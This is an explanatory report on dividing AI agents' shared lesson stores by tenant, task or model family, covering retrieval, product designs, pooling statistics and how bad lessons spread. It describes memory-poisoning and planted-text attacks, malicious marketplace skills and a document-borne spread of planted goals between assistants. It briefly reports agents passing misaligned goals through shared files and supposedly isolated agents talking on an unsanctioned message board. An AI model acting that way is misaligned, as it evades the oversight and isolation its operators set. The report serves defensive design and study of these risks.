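# Partitioning agent lesson stores by tenant, task or model family

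## What a lesson store is and how it is divided

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by taking actions (running commands, editing files, calling other software) and reading the results. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change while it works. So if an agent spends an hour finding out why a program will not compile, the next day's run cannot use what it found unless the agent saved it where the next run will read it.

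A lesson is text or code that an agent stores after a task so that later runs can use it. A lesson store is the database or set of files, outside the model's weights, from which agents retrieve lessons. The idea goes back at least to Reflexion, a 2023 system that stored an agent's written reflections on its own attempts. By 2026, GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and IBM offered some form of agent memory in their products.

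One store can serve a single agent or a whole fleet. *Empowering Real-World* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents in industry, places memory shared by several agents at the fourth of its five levels of maturity, above the agent that learns only from its own history. Agents that share a store can use each other's lessons without repeating the experiences behind them. They also get each other's mistakes and any private information that ended up in the text. To limit this, an operator can split the store into partitions, each of which only a defined group of agents may read and write.

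### The life of one lesson

Take a company that runs a coding agent for many customers, two of which are Alder and Birch (both invented). Alder asks the agent to repair a failing build, the automated sequence of steps that turns source code into a working program. The compile step stops because a module is missing. The agent searches the repository, finds no such file, writes one by hand and gets a different error. Eventually it notices that a script generates the module from a schema, a file describing the data, and that the build never runs this script. It runs the script and the build passes. The record of all this, which researchers call a trajectory, is forty steps long, and most of the steps are dead ends. What goes into the store is much shorter:

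> Generate code before compiling. If the compiler reports a missing module and the repository holds a schema with the same name, run the generator script first. Do not write the module by hand. Alder's script fetches its schemas from the server cedar-7.

A language model does the condensing. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) first had a model read the task and the trajectory and judge, without an answer key, whether the agent had succeeded. The model then wrote several items per trajectory, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a body, drawing strategies from successes and pitfalls from failures. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes the raw material as reusable decisions mixed with task-specific identifiers, temporary paths and long tool outputs, from which the distilling model has to pick what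 to keep. It picked imperfectly for Alder's build. The first three sentences would help anyone whose build generates code, but the fourth helps only Alder and reveals the name of one of Alder's servers to everyone who reads the store.

A new lesson can be stored simply by appending it to the old ones, as Ouyang and colleagues did. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM, 2026) found that this fills a store with near-copies, because many agents run into the same problem and each records it. The IBM software therefore groups similar lessons and has a model merge those that give the same advice. From 147 trajectories of one model, it extracted 290 lessons and merged them into 191, of which 144 came from a single lesson. Each merged entry keeps a count of the lessons it came from, along with labels such as the source task. Merging also complicates ownership.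 If Alder's build lesson and a similar one from Birch become a single entry in a common store, the entry belongs to neither customer, and Alder's data can no longer be removed just by deleting a row.

A week later another agent faces a build that cannot find a module. The software converts the new task's description into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and compares it with the embeddings in the store. It inserts the closest few matches into the agent's instructions. The agent reads the lesson, runs the generator script and does not repeat the attempts that failed. Ouyang and colleagues match the new task against past experiences and retrieve the lessons attached to them, while Jayaram and colleagues compare it with the task each lesson came from.

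Lessons can improve an agent's results, though the gains vary. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites, Ouyang and colleagues raised the success rate of a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent from 40.5% to 48.8% and that of a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent from 41.7% to 46.3%. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, Jayaram and colleagues raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 79.8% to 89.3%, but GLM-5 scored 87.5% both with and without its lessons.

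Closeness in embedding space is a weak guide to usefulness, though. Jayaram and colleagues found that the average similarity between task and lessons was nearly identical for tasks that lessons had improved (0.463) and tasks that had got worse (0.468). One lesson that many runs had independently produced was to keep fetching pages of results until a page had fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it took the first page for the last one and failed a task that it had passed without memory. Similarity also doesn't indicate whose lesson it is. If Birch's and Alder's builds fail in similar ways, a search over an undivided store will return the name of Alder's server to Birch's agent.

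### One store, divided three ways

A tenant is a customer, organisation or user whose data a shared service must keep separate from everyone else's. A model family is a set of models from one developer and lineage, which are likely to behave similarly and make similar errors. Suppose that two tenants, Alder and Birch, both use the agent for build repair and code review (checking a colleague's proposed changes), and that for each task they run some agents on family P and some on family Q. That makes eight groups of agents. Alder's build repair agents on family P wrote the lesson.

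| Division of the store | Groups that can read the lesson | Groups that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None | All eight | None |
| By tenant | Alder's four | Birch's four |
| By task | The four that repair builds, at both customers | The four that review code, Alder's own included |
| By model family | The four on family P, at both customers | The four on family Q, including Alder's own build repair |
| By tenant, then by task | Alder's two build-repair groups | The other six |
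| By all three | The group that wrote it | The other seven |

Each single division leaves the lesson with four of the eight groups, but a different four each time. A division by tenant keeps the server name inside Alder and lets Alder's code reviewers use the lesson to flag a change that edits a schema without regenerating the module, but Birch's build agents have to go through the same dead ends again. A division by task gives Birch's build agents the lesson, including the server name, but Alder's reviewers lose it. A division by model family looks odd from the customer's side because Alder's build agents on family Q lose a lesson about their own repository, while Birch's code reviewers on family P gain one they will rarely need. The case for it depends on whether models from different lineages can follow each other's notes, and whether they would go wrong in the same way when they do.

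An operator can combine divisions by nesting or crossing them. Nesting puts one boundary inside another, as in the last two rows of the table, so an agent can read a lesson only if it matches the writer on every division. With 500 customers, four tasks and three model families, nesting creates 6,000 partitions, each with on average one six-thousandth of the service's experience to learn from. With crossing, each agent reads from two stores, say one for its tenant and one for its task, and a lesson written to both reaches every agent that matches on either. Alder's build lesson would then reach six of the eight groups, all except Birch's two groups of code reviewers. "We divide by tenant and by task" could describe either arrangement, even though nesting narrows a lesson's readership and crossing widens it.

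### Hard and soft partitions

Partitions can also be hard or soft. A hard partition is a separate store, or one whose boundary the storage layer enforces regardless of what the agent requests. A soft partition is a label or ranking rule inside one shared store that favours or filters lessons at retrieval. If the partition between Alder and Birch is hard, a Birch agent's request for Alder's lessons is refused. If the partition between build repair and code review is soft, the search gives more weight to lessons from the same task, so a reviewer mostly sees review lessons but still gets the build lesson when it is relevant enough.

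A soft boundary is easy to move, and less is lost than with a hard one if it is drawn in the wrong place. But it depends on its labels. An early version of IBM's merging step rebuilt each merged lesson's labels from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any field not on the list. Losing a tenant label this way would remove the tenant boundary for that lesson.

*AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, from Amazon Web Services, gives an example of hard partitioning. It divides memory into namespaces, which look like folder paths. In the template `/support-agent/{actorId}/preferences`, the system fills in the user's identifier at the time of the call, so every user gets a separate partition without anyone creating it by hand. The permission policy attached to the agent's role lists the paths the agent may access, so if the agent builds the wrong path, the permission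 system refuses the request.

AWS lists five ways to divide a store: by session, user, tenant, agent or group. Dividing by agent is close to dividing by task when each agent has one job. The list does not include model family. AWS also accepts a product knowledge base that all support agents read, under a path such as `/support-agent/shared/product-knowledge`, as a legitimate partition if someone has named it and granted access to it role by role. It objects to sharing by default, where every agent reads one pool because nobody decided otherwise and a single planted entry (memory poisoning) reaches them all. Under this approach, Alder's build lesson would go to Alder's own path, and a version without the server name could go in a shared path for build errors.

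Mem0, a memory service that developers add to their own agents, is a borderline case between a hard and a soft partition. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys how three providers, including Mem0, separate their users' memories. Mem0 keeps all entries in the same physical storage, tags each one with identifiers for the user, the agent, the run and the application, and filters queries on those tags. A query that carries one user's identifier never returns another user's entries. The partition is hard if the operator's server always writes the identifier into the query, because the agent then can't get around the filter. If the agent writes it instead, the separation depends on the agent using the right identifier.

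### Where current products draw the line

The other two providers in that survey, OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, make each memory available only to one user's account. That suits memory consisting largely of personal facts, but it suits procedural lessons less well, as a case from IBM's office-automation platform, watsonx Orchestrate, illustrates. An agent there tried to submit an expense claim before converting the photographed receipt to a format the system accepts, and had to call the submission tool twice. The lesson it stored was retrieved when a different employee's claim arrived with another unsuitable image file. This time the agent converted the file first and submitted once, taking 10 steps instead of 13. Jayaram and colleagues present this as a single trace and make no claim about the size of the benefit, but a store with one partition per employee would have made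 the lesson unavailable for the second claim.

Coding agents mostly divide their lessons by repository, the folder that holds one project's code and its history. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a lesson as a subject, a fact, a reason and citations to the lines of code that support the fact. The agent is meant to check those lines before relying on the lesson. Only the work of contributors with write permission can create a lesson, and only tasks in the same repository can use it. Lessons are not divided by task within a repository, so the coding agent can apply what the code-review agent learns. In GitHub's own randomised comparison, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had these lessons and 83% when it did not. This is good evidence for sharing lessons between tasks within one repository, but the comparison did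 not test sharing between repositories, which the design rules out.

Alder's lesson would fit this scheme, since GitHub lists build commands among the facts for repository memory. All of Alder's contributors to that repository could benefit if they have the feature switched on, but the lesson would not be available in Alder's other repositories, so the partition is narrower than the tenant. Personal preferences follow the user across repositories, but GitHub files them under the organisation that pays for the user's licence and retrieves them only while that licence is active. A contractor with one licence from Alder and another from Birch thus has two sets. GitHub deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days. In March 2026 it switched the feature on by default for individual paying subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026), but in companies an administrator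 has to enable it. Since May, the prompt that asks permission to save an entry has also shown whether only the user or every contributor will see it (GitHub, 2026).

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, also keeps one set of notes per repository, and the feature is on by default. But Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* specifies that the notes stay on one machine, so if the agent learned Alder's build fix on one developer's laptop, other developers would not have it. OpenAI's Codex, where the feature is off by default, stores what it learns, including "known pitfalls", in the developer's home directory, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. Because that directory belongs to a person rather than a project, the contractor who works for both Alder and Birch could carry a lesson from one to the other without noticing. Someone who uses both tools on the same code also has two stores,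 one for each vendor's models, which in effect divides the lessons by model family, though this seems to be accidental.

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for companies that build their own agents, lets customers decide most of how their stores are divided. Each store belongs to a workspace, a subdivision of the customer's account. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a developer can attach up to eight stores to one session and might create one per end user, team or project. If a store is attached as read-only, the file system itself rejects writes to it. Stores are read-write by default, and Anthropic warns against keeping that setting for shared material when the agent handles untrusted input. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives an example of the crossed layout described above: an organisation-wide store that agents can only read, and a store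 for each user that they can also write to.

In the coding tools, a developer usually decides what goes into the read-only store, and copies useful notes into an instruction file that the whole team's agents load. OpenAI tells developers to keep required team guidance in such a file, and *Rules* describes project-wide and team-wide versions for the code editor Cursor. Engineers use "promotion" to mean the authorised copying of a lesson from one partition to others or to a shared pool. An operator of a divided store therefore has to decide where the boundaries should run and what may cross them. Deciding what may cross looks easy for Alder's lesson, since three of its sentences could go to Birch and one should stay with Alder. It gets harder when there are thousands of lessons, and when the same kind of model that wrote them has to sort them.

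## How a bad lesson spreads and which routes a partition closes

A bad lesson is a stored lesson that lowers performance or causes harm when an agent follows it. Some begin as an agent's mistake, some were correct for the user who prompted them, and some come from outsiders who want to influence the agent. The origin matters because a partition helps only if it separates the agent that stored the lesson from the agents it would harm.

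### Honest mistakes

Alder's lesson applied only if the repository held a schema with the missing module's name. If the model that condensed the run had left out that condition, the lesson would still be right for Alder's build, but an agent in a repository where someone had deleted the module by accident would look for a generator that doesn't exist. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point to this condensing step as a source of error because a model has to judge which details of a run mattered, and a rule that worked once may depend on conditions the next task lacks.

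Models often judge this badly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills (stored procedures that an agent can load for a task), cites a benchmark on which curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average. Skills that agents wrote themselves lowered pass rates by 1.3 points, because they contained incorrect or overly specific rules. ReasoningBank and IBM's system did better with lessons their own agents had written, so the loss isn't inevitable.

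Wang and colleagues also measured how a wrong rule affects an agent's performance. They had GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills for AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. Each pair gave a correct and an incorrect procedure for the same kind of task. Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted the same 30 tasks under three conditions. It succeeded on 23% without skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the incorrect ones. With the incorrect skills it completed about one task fewer than with none, and Wang and colleagues give no measure of uncertainty, so that difference may be noise. It completed six fewer tasks with the incorrect skills than with the correct ones. On these figures, most of the loss from a bad lesson is the missed benefit of a good one.

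### Lessons that are right for someone else

A lesson that was correct when it was stored can also do damage. Say a hospital's utilisation reviewer asks an agent for the three most frequent procedures and adds that a procedure repeated on the same patient should count once. The agent writes a database query that counts unique patients, and stores it. Later a colleague asks the same question without that condition. The agent reuses the stored query and gives the colleague the wrong ranking.

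Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, wrote 34 conventions of this kind by hand, each reasonable for the user who asked for it. They tested 25 on an agent that queries two hospital record collections, MIMIC-III and eICU, and keeps past questions and solutions in a shared memory. They tested the other nine in a simulated Slack workspace, where the agent sees its conversations with all earlier users. In the workspace, one user established that #general was only for official announcements, and the agent then posted another user's survey in a channel with half as many readers.

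For each convention, Yang and colleagues picked up to three later tasks on a related subject. Using GPT-4o, they ran each task three times with the first user's conversation in the shared state and three times without it. They counted a run as contaminated if the earlier conversation made the result worse. They then repeated the test with a sanitising step, in which a model rewrites each record before storage to remove anything specific to one user.

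| Setting | Contaminated runs | Contaminated runs with sanitising |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (shared memory) | 59.6% | 41% |
| eICU (shared memory) | 70.7% | 33% |
| Slack (shared conversation) | 57.4% | 6% |

These rates describe what an agent does once it sees another user's lesson, not how often contamination would happen in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues kept only later tasks that the agent solved when the shared state was clean. For the hospital records, the memory held five entries and the agent retrieved four of them, so it was almost certain to see the convention. In a store with thousands of entries, an agent would see another user's lesson less often.

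Users would have trouble noticing the failures, though, because most were wrong answers rather than runs that produced no answer. The share was 98% on eICU and 59% on MIMIC-III, where the queries are more complicated and break more easily.

Sanitising worked well on Slack because the shared state there was only text. The hospital agent also stored code, which the sanitiser did not change. In one case a user wanted only the size of a change in a patient's respiration. The sanitiser removed this request from the stored question, but the stored code still subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. A later user who asked for the change got 26, when the correct answer was −1.

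A model can't use its general knowledge to reject a rule like "count each patient once", because nothing in that knowledge contradicts it. In the tests reported in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, models corrected planted facts that conflicted with what they already knew, but not planted preferences or personas. Labelling each preference with its owner doesn't always stop an agent from applying it to another user. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents were told to treat the current user's preferences as authoritative but still sometimes applied someone else's, such as a taste for business-class flights.

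The reviewer and the colleague work for the same hospital, so a partition by tenant would leave them sharing a store. The boundary would have to run between users, or between departments with different reporting rules.

### Planted text

An agent that repairs builds reads error messages, documentation and other people's code. Anyone who can write to those sources can try to get a sentence into the agent's lessons. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) describes attacks that plant content in an agent's stored state during one interaction and take effect in a later one, possibly when a user makes an unrelated and harmless request. Agents that mostly resisted manipulation within a single interaction were still vulnerable to these delayed attacks. Reusable skills were more vulnerable overall than ordinary memory or the current session's context.

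Some skills are malicious before any agent stores them. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 98,380 skills on public marketplaces that found 157 deliberately malicious ones, or about one in 630. A company that loads a few dozen carefully chosen skills will probably never load a malicious one. A fleet of agents that searches a marketplace on its own might, and if the agents share a store, a malicious skill that one agent picks becomes available to all of them.

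### How one bad lesson becomes many

An operator who finds a bad lesson may not be able to undo its effects by deleting it, because agents imitate what they retrieve, and the records of what they did are used to create new lessons.

Suppose Alder's agent had stored the opposite advice, to write a missing module by hand. The next agent with a missing module follows it, and this time the handwritten file happens to be good enough for the build to pass, so the system records the run as a success. When a model condenses that record, it produces a new lesson recommending the same thing, possibly in different words. It can do this without having the first lesson in its input. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. Deleting the first lesson then leaves both the record and the second lesson in place.

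Wu and colleagues measured this kind of copying with planted code, which they could recognise wherever it reappeared. Their coding agents kept a library of small programs, called skills. For each task, an agent retrieved the five closest matches and could then write and store a new skill. The researchers put eight malicious skills among 232 ordinary ones and gave six models 153 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects. A planted skill could spread without being run, because agents could copy from it while writing their own. Depending on the model, the agent wrote and stored a new malicious skill in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, a share Wu and colleagues call the self-poisoning rate. By the end, the libraries held 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as the researchers had planted.

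The self-poisoning rate is the rate at which agents retrieve a planted skill multiplied by the rate at which they copy it once retrieved. The retrieval rate was 78.4% for every model because they all used the same search. The copying rate ranged from 25.9% for GPT-OSS to 53.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which therefore had the highest self-poisoning rate, 41.8% (0.784 × 0.533). A partition changes only the retrieval rate, which falls to zero for agents outside the partition that holds the planted skill. Agents inside it are still as likely to copy the skill when they retrieve it.

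Wu and colleagues designed the planted code to invite copying. Without the inviting features, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's copying rate fell from 41.8% to 11.1%. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how often an agent would copy an ordinary bad skill, though it comes from one model. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions cut the copying rate to at most 6.7% even with the inviting features present, with no significant loss in completed tasks.

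In another of their tests, they kept the eight planted skills but cut the ordinary ones from 232 to 64, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate rose from 41.8% to 60.1%. The planted skills appeared in more searches because they had fewer ordinary ones to compete with. Partitioning also makes stores smaller, so a bad lesson may have more influence within its partition than it would have had in the undivided store, even though it reaches fewer agents.

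### When copies outlive the original

Wu and colleagues next removed the planted skills after an initial round and let the agents continue for five more rounds, replacing half of the library each time. With Qwen3, the self-poisoning rate kept rising and reached 68%, entirely through copies that the agents had written. The rate rose by about five percentage points to 29.4% with Gemma4 and held steady with Devstral. The copies faded immediately with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax, and slowly with GPT-OSS.

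To explain the difference, they borrow the reproduction number from epidemiology:

ρ = c × q × φ

Here c is the probability that an agent copies a bad skill after retrieving it, q is the expected number of times agents retrieve it per round, and φ is the share of newly written skills that survive the turnover of the library. ρ is the average number of bad skills that each bad skill leaves in the next round. If agents copy half the time (c = 0.5), retrieve the skill three times a round (q = 3) and half of the new skills survive (φ = 0.5), then ρ is 0.75 and the copies die out. With five retrievals a round, ρ is 1.25 and the copies can persist without the original.

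DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied more readily than any other model, but its copies disappeared because it wrote skills for narrow purposes and later searches didn't return them. Qwen3 and Gemma4 wrote general-purpose skills that kept turning up in unrelated tasks. Breadth makes a lesson worth sharing, but it also helps a bad lesson survive. The formula isn't a reliable predictor, though, because it predicted that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's copies would survive. Wu and colleagues attribute this error to an effect the formula leaves out, in which several copies of the same narrow skill crowd one another out of the search results.

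Dividing a store doesn't necessarily reduce ρ. With ten equal partitions, each has a tenth of the tasks but also about a tenth of the lessons competing for retrieval, so agents retrieve the average lesson about as often as before. A bad lesson can keep reproducing inside its partition, but the boundary limits how many agents it can reach.

It is less certain that honest mistakes reproduce like this. Wang and colleagues traced stored lessons back to the earlier lessons that agents were shown during the runs that produced them. In most of six settings, lessons with a harmful ancestor were more often harmful, by up to 55 percentage points. But they counted a lesson as harmful if tasks that retrieved it went worse than tasks that didn't, which could happen just because it was retrieved for harder tasks. They also don't report the size of each group, and they treat the result as descriptive only.

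Their experiments on discarding lessons are stronger evidence that keeping them lowers performance. They compared agents that wrote guidance for the current task and then discarded it with agents that stored it for later. Both kept the raw records of their runs. Discarding the guidance gave better results in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. In a wider test over nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents that kept the records and discarded the guidance succeeded on 59.9% of tasks, while agents that retrieved only stored lessons succeeded on 49.0%. Stored lessons were still better than no memory, since a plain agent that carried nothing over between tasks averaged about 41%.

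Discarding lessons doesn't completely remove the influence of old mistakes, because the records still show what the agents did. It would also make sharing between customers harder, because the full record of Alder's run contains the server name and everything else a good condensing step would have left out.

### The routes between agents

A bad lesson can get from one agent to another in several ways, and a partition blocks one of them.

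| Route | What happens | Does a partition close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared retrieval | The second agent's search returns the lesson from a common store | Yes, if the boundary separates the two agents and the system enforces it |
| Shared documents and other artefacts | The first agent writes the lesson into a report, file or piece of code, and the second agent reads it | No |
| Messages and shared prompts | The lesson reaches the second agent in a message or in instructions common to both | No |
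| The same mistake elsewhere | The second agent arrives at the lesson by itself, because it runs on the same model or reads the same outside source | No |
| Promotion | Someone copies the lesson into another partition or a shared pool | No, which leaves the check at the crossing as the only protection |

The evidence for the first row comes mainly from work on privacy, where the path is the same. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which one user's entries reached another because the agent searched a pooled store. Partitioning the store could block this path, as could filtering entries by owner or checking ownership after the search returns them. Of the three, only the partition keeps working when a label goes missing or a filter has a bug.

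#### Documents that carry a lesson across

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests the second route under conditions that should favour containment. Every simulated user had a personal assistant with a private memory. The assistants had no common store and couldn't message each other, so each was in effect a hard partition. Users asked their assistants to read documents and write new ones for other people, as colleagues and friends normally do. The researchers planted text in a single document and followed what happened in 36 simulated workflows of 3 to 12 people.

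An assistant that read the document might store the planted goal in its memory and later write it into an unrelated document, which a colleague's assistant then read. The goal reached the memories of 38% of assistants when they ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% on Kimi-K2.6, 85% on GPT-OSS-120B and 98% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In larger workflows of 30 people that started from three planted documents, it reached 60% to 100% of assistants, and the longest chains passed through eight assistants.

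The spread was limited mainly because most of the documents that unaffected assistants read were clean. An assistant that read an affected document adopted the goal between 69% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. A few widely read documents caused much of the spread. One of them led, directly or through other assistants, to 22 of the 30 infections in its workflow over 41 time steps. Resetting one assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak, because the affected documents are still in circulation and can affect it again. An operator with limited time could sensibly check the most widely read documents first.

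These were determined attacks on poorly defended assistants. The researchers tuned the planted text for each model, which took 4,002 development jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna, and in the main tests the attacker also ran an outside service that kept the text from degrading as it spread. Strict limits on outgoing connections would block that service. The software screened nothing before writing it to memory. An honest mistake has none of these advantages, so it should spread less far by this route. But if Alder's agent writes a wrong build instruction into a project's documentation, every agent that later works on the project will read it, whichever lesson store it uses.

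How much this matters depends on how many documents cross the boundary. Colleagues exchange documents all day, while Alder and Birch may share only some open-source code. A partition between Alder and Birch therefore leaks less through this route than one between two teams at Alder.

Agents can also use files this way without an outside attacker. The survey of memory security describes agents given misaligned goals in their system prompts. When the researchers disabled the agents' dedicated memory, some passed those goals to later agents through shared files. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

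#### The same mistake in separate stores

Two agents can also acquire the same bad lesson without any contact. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) reports a small experiment with simulated robots that distinguishes this from spreading. When one call to a language model decided the actions of two robots, misleading input to the first could affect the second. Giving each robot its own call stopped this, but it didn't help either robot resist misleading input that both received. The experiment had only five runs per condition, so the exact rates are unreliable.

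In the IBM experiments, many runs independently produced the lesson about fetching pages of results that later made an agent stop too early. If each of those runs had written to a separate store, most of the stores would still have ended up with the lesson, and an operator would have had to find and correct it many times instead of once in a merged entry.

Planted text can arrive this way as well. If agents at Alder and Birch both retrieve the same malicious skill from a public marketplace, the boundary between the two customers doesn't stop it from reaching both. Whether the agents then copy the malicious code depends on the model. In tests by Wu and colleagues, each model copied all five kinds of malicious code at close to its usual rate, so if both customers' agents run on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both will tend to copy it. The type of work also matters. On a second software benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's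 self-poisoning rate fell to 24.6%, while MiniMax's rose from 20.3% to 30.7%.

Using different models would make identical failures less likely, but it wouldn't make any one agent safe. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* covers 20 models from nine families, and planted content could contaminate all of them, at rates between 20% and 100%. Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a fault that appears in several places because of a shared source. Adding partitions doesn't reduce these failures, so the larger the share of bad lessons that come from a shared source, the fewer partitions are worth having.

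## Calculating how many partitions are worth having

No one can calculate exactly how many partitions a real fleet should have, because the answer depends on how many bad lessons will turn up and how long they will go unnoticed. Rough models can show which quantities matter most. The model of when pooling helps comes from published work on machine learning. The model of the drawbacks of having a given number of partitions is an illustration devised for this report. All numbers not credited to a source are invented.

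### When pooling helps

The same lesson can work more often for one customer than for another. Running the generator script first might fix a missing module in 60% of Alder's cases but only 45% of Birch's, because Birch's developers more often delete files by accident. Each customer can only estimate the lesson's success rate from its own agents' attempts, and after ten tries that estimate can easily be off by 15 percentage points. With a bad estimate, an agent may keep a bad lesson or drop a good one.

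In *Model-sharing Games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) worked out when parties in this position should combine their estimates. Their example is a group of hospitals that want to know how well a procedure works and can average their results but not share patient data. A hospital with few patients gets a noisy estimate on its own. Averaging reduces the noise, but the hospitals treat different kinds of patients, so the average may be wrong for any one hospital.

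Say each tenant has n trials. Let v be the variance of a single trial, which measures how much results scatter around the tenant's true rate, and let s be the variance of the true rates between tenants. The expected squared error of a tenant's estimate is then:

- learning alone: v/n
- pooling k equal tenants: v/(kn) + s(1 − 1/k)

Pooling divides the noise by k because there are k times as many trials. The term with s is the penalty for averaging over tenants that differ. It is zero for a single tenant and approaches s as the pool grows and each tenant's own results count for less.

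Subtracting the pooled error from the local one gives (v/n − s)(1 − 1/k), so pooling has the lower error when n is below v/s. The number of tenants doesn't affect this threshold, but adding tenants increases the gain or loss from pooling.

For a pass/fail trial with a success rate near 50%, v is 0.25. If the tenants' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, s is 0.01 and the threshold is 25 trials. The threshold rises to 100 trials if the standard deviation is 5 points, and falls to about 6 if it is 20 points. An operator can only estimate s by comparing tenants, which is a problem if nobody is allowed to see more than one tenant's data.

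The threshold applies to each lesson separately. If Alder's builds hit a missing module every week, Alder has 25 trials in six months and can rely on its own record. A failure that happens twice a year takes over a decade to reach 25 trials, so Alder would benefit from Birch's experience with that one.

### Partial pooling

An operator can choose a middle option between one common estimate and fully separate ones. A case study for the statistics software Stan distinguishes complete pooling, which assumes that every group has the same success rate, from no pooling, which assumes that the groups' rates are unrelated. Partial pooling, the middle option, gives each group its own rate but assumes that all the rates come from one population. A model built this way, called a hierarchical model, estimates the population's spread from the data. The wider the spread, the less one group's results influence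 another's estimate.

In the simple case above, each tenant's estimate becomes a weighted average of its own record and the pooled record of all tenants. Its own record gets a weight of n/(n + v/s), which is 29% after 10 trials, 50% after 25 and 80% after 100. The threshold of 25 trials is therefore also the point where the two records get equal weight.

The table applies Donahue and Kleinberg's formulas to 20 tenants, with the typical error (the square root of the squared error) in brackets.

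| Trials per tenant | Separate | Fully pooled | Partially pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0250 (16 points) | 0.0108 (10 points) | 0.0080 (9 points) |
| 25 | 0.0100 (10 points) | 0.0100 (10 points) | 0.0053 (7 points) |
| 100 | 0.0025 (5 points) | 0.0096 (10 points) | 0.0020 (4.5 points) |

Full pooling hardly improves with more trials because most of its error comes from real differences between tenants. Partial pooling has the lowest error in every row. Its advantage is largest around the threshold, where its squared error is little more than half that of either alternative. Twenty tenants are enough to get most of the benefit, since an unlimited number would only lower the error at 10 trials from 0.0080 to 0.0071.

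Pulling individual estimates towards the group's average helped even more in a well-known test with baseball players. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) used the batting averages of 18 players after 45 attempts each to predict their averages for the rest of the season. The total squared error was 17.56 on the paper's scale when each player's own average was the prediction, and 5.01 when every player's average was moved 79% of the way towards the group's.

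The predictions got worse for three of the players, though. One was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was known to be exceptional. He had hit .400 so far, partial pooling predicted .290, and he went on to hit .346. When they put a mild limit on how far any estimate could move, his prediction rose to .334 and the total error fell to about 4.5. Pooling can also pull an unusual tenant's estimate too far toward the average. With 10 trials and a true rate 20 percentage points from the average, a tenant would have a squared error of about 0.038 under full pooling, compared with 0.025 alone and about 0.022 under partial pooling.

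The right amount of pooling varies widely between subjects. *Bayesian hierarchical analysis of a multifaceted program against extreme poverty* (2021) found pooling of only 2% to 7% between the sites of one anti-poverty programme, so each site's estimate rested almost entirely on its own data. Lessons about a public compiler may behave like the baseball data, while lessons about one company's approval rules may be closer to the anti-poverty sites. When the right amount is not yet known, *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) suggests complete pooling as a natural starting point, since it has the fewest parameters and usually predicts unseen data more reliably than no pooling. This advice is meant for statistical work, where deliberately planted data is not usually a concern.

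#### Tenants of different sizes

Tenants rarely have equal amounts of experience, and adding a large one to a pool can increase the error for the small ones. Donahue and Kleinberg give an example with a threshold of 10 trials, in which two small parties have 5 trials each and a large one has 25. Each small party has an error of 2 alone and 1.5 when pooled with the other. If the large party joins them, their error rises to 1.55, because the pooled estimate mostly describes the large party. The large party's error is 0.40 alone, 0.39 when pooled with one small party and 0.41 when pooled with both. The only stable arrangement is for the small parties to pool with each other and leave the large one out.

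Letting each party choose a single weight between its own estimate and the common one doesn't fully resolve the conflict. In another of their examples, three small parties still did slightly better without a large one. The conflict disappears if each party can weight every other party separately, because it can then give an unhelpful partner a weight of zero.

If parties choose their own groups, the result may be worse than what a central operator could arrange. *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (2021) proves that the average error of a stable grouping is at most nine times the lowest achievable, and gives an efficient method for finding the best grouping. An operator that assigns tenants to partitions can use the best grouping directly, but it still has to estimate v and s.

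#### From averages to lessons

An agent can't average lessons because they are text, so the nearest equivalent of partial pooling is the crossed layout, in which an agent reads both its tenant's store and a common one. A ranking rule could favour the tenant's own lessons more as the tenant gains experience. Tenants could also pool results without pooling text. For example, Alder and Birch might each report that a generic lesson about generated code worked in 6 of 10 attempts. Neither would have to reveal anything else, provided the operator could tell that both reports were about the same lesson.

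These formulas assume that all error is random noise that shrinks with more data. The error from a planted lesson is deliberate and doesn't shrink this way, and how much damage the lesson does depends on how many tenants read it.

### The cost of k partitions

Suppose an operator divides N tenants into k equal partitions and counts failed tasks. Good lessons cost failures because each partition has to learn them for itself. Bad lessons cost failures in the partition where they start, until someone removes them. The total is:

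C(k) = Gmk + BhND/k

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
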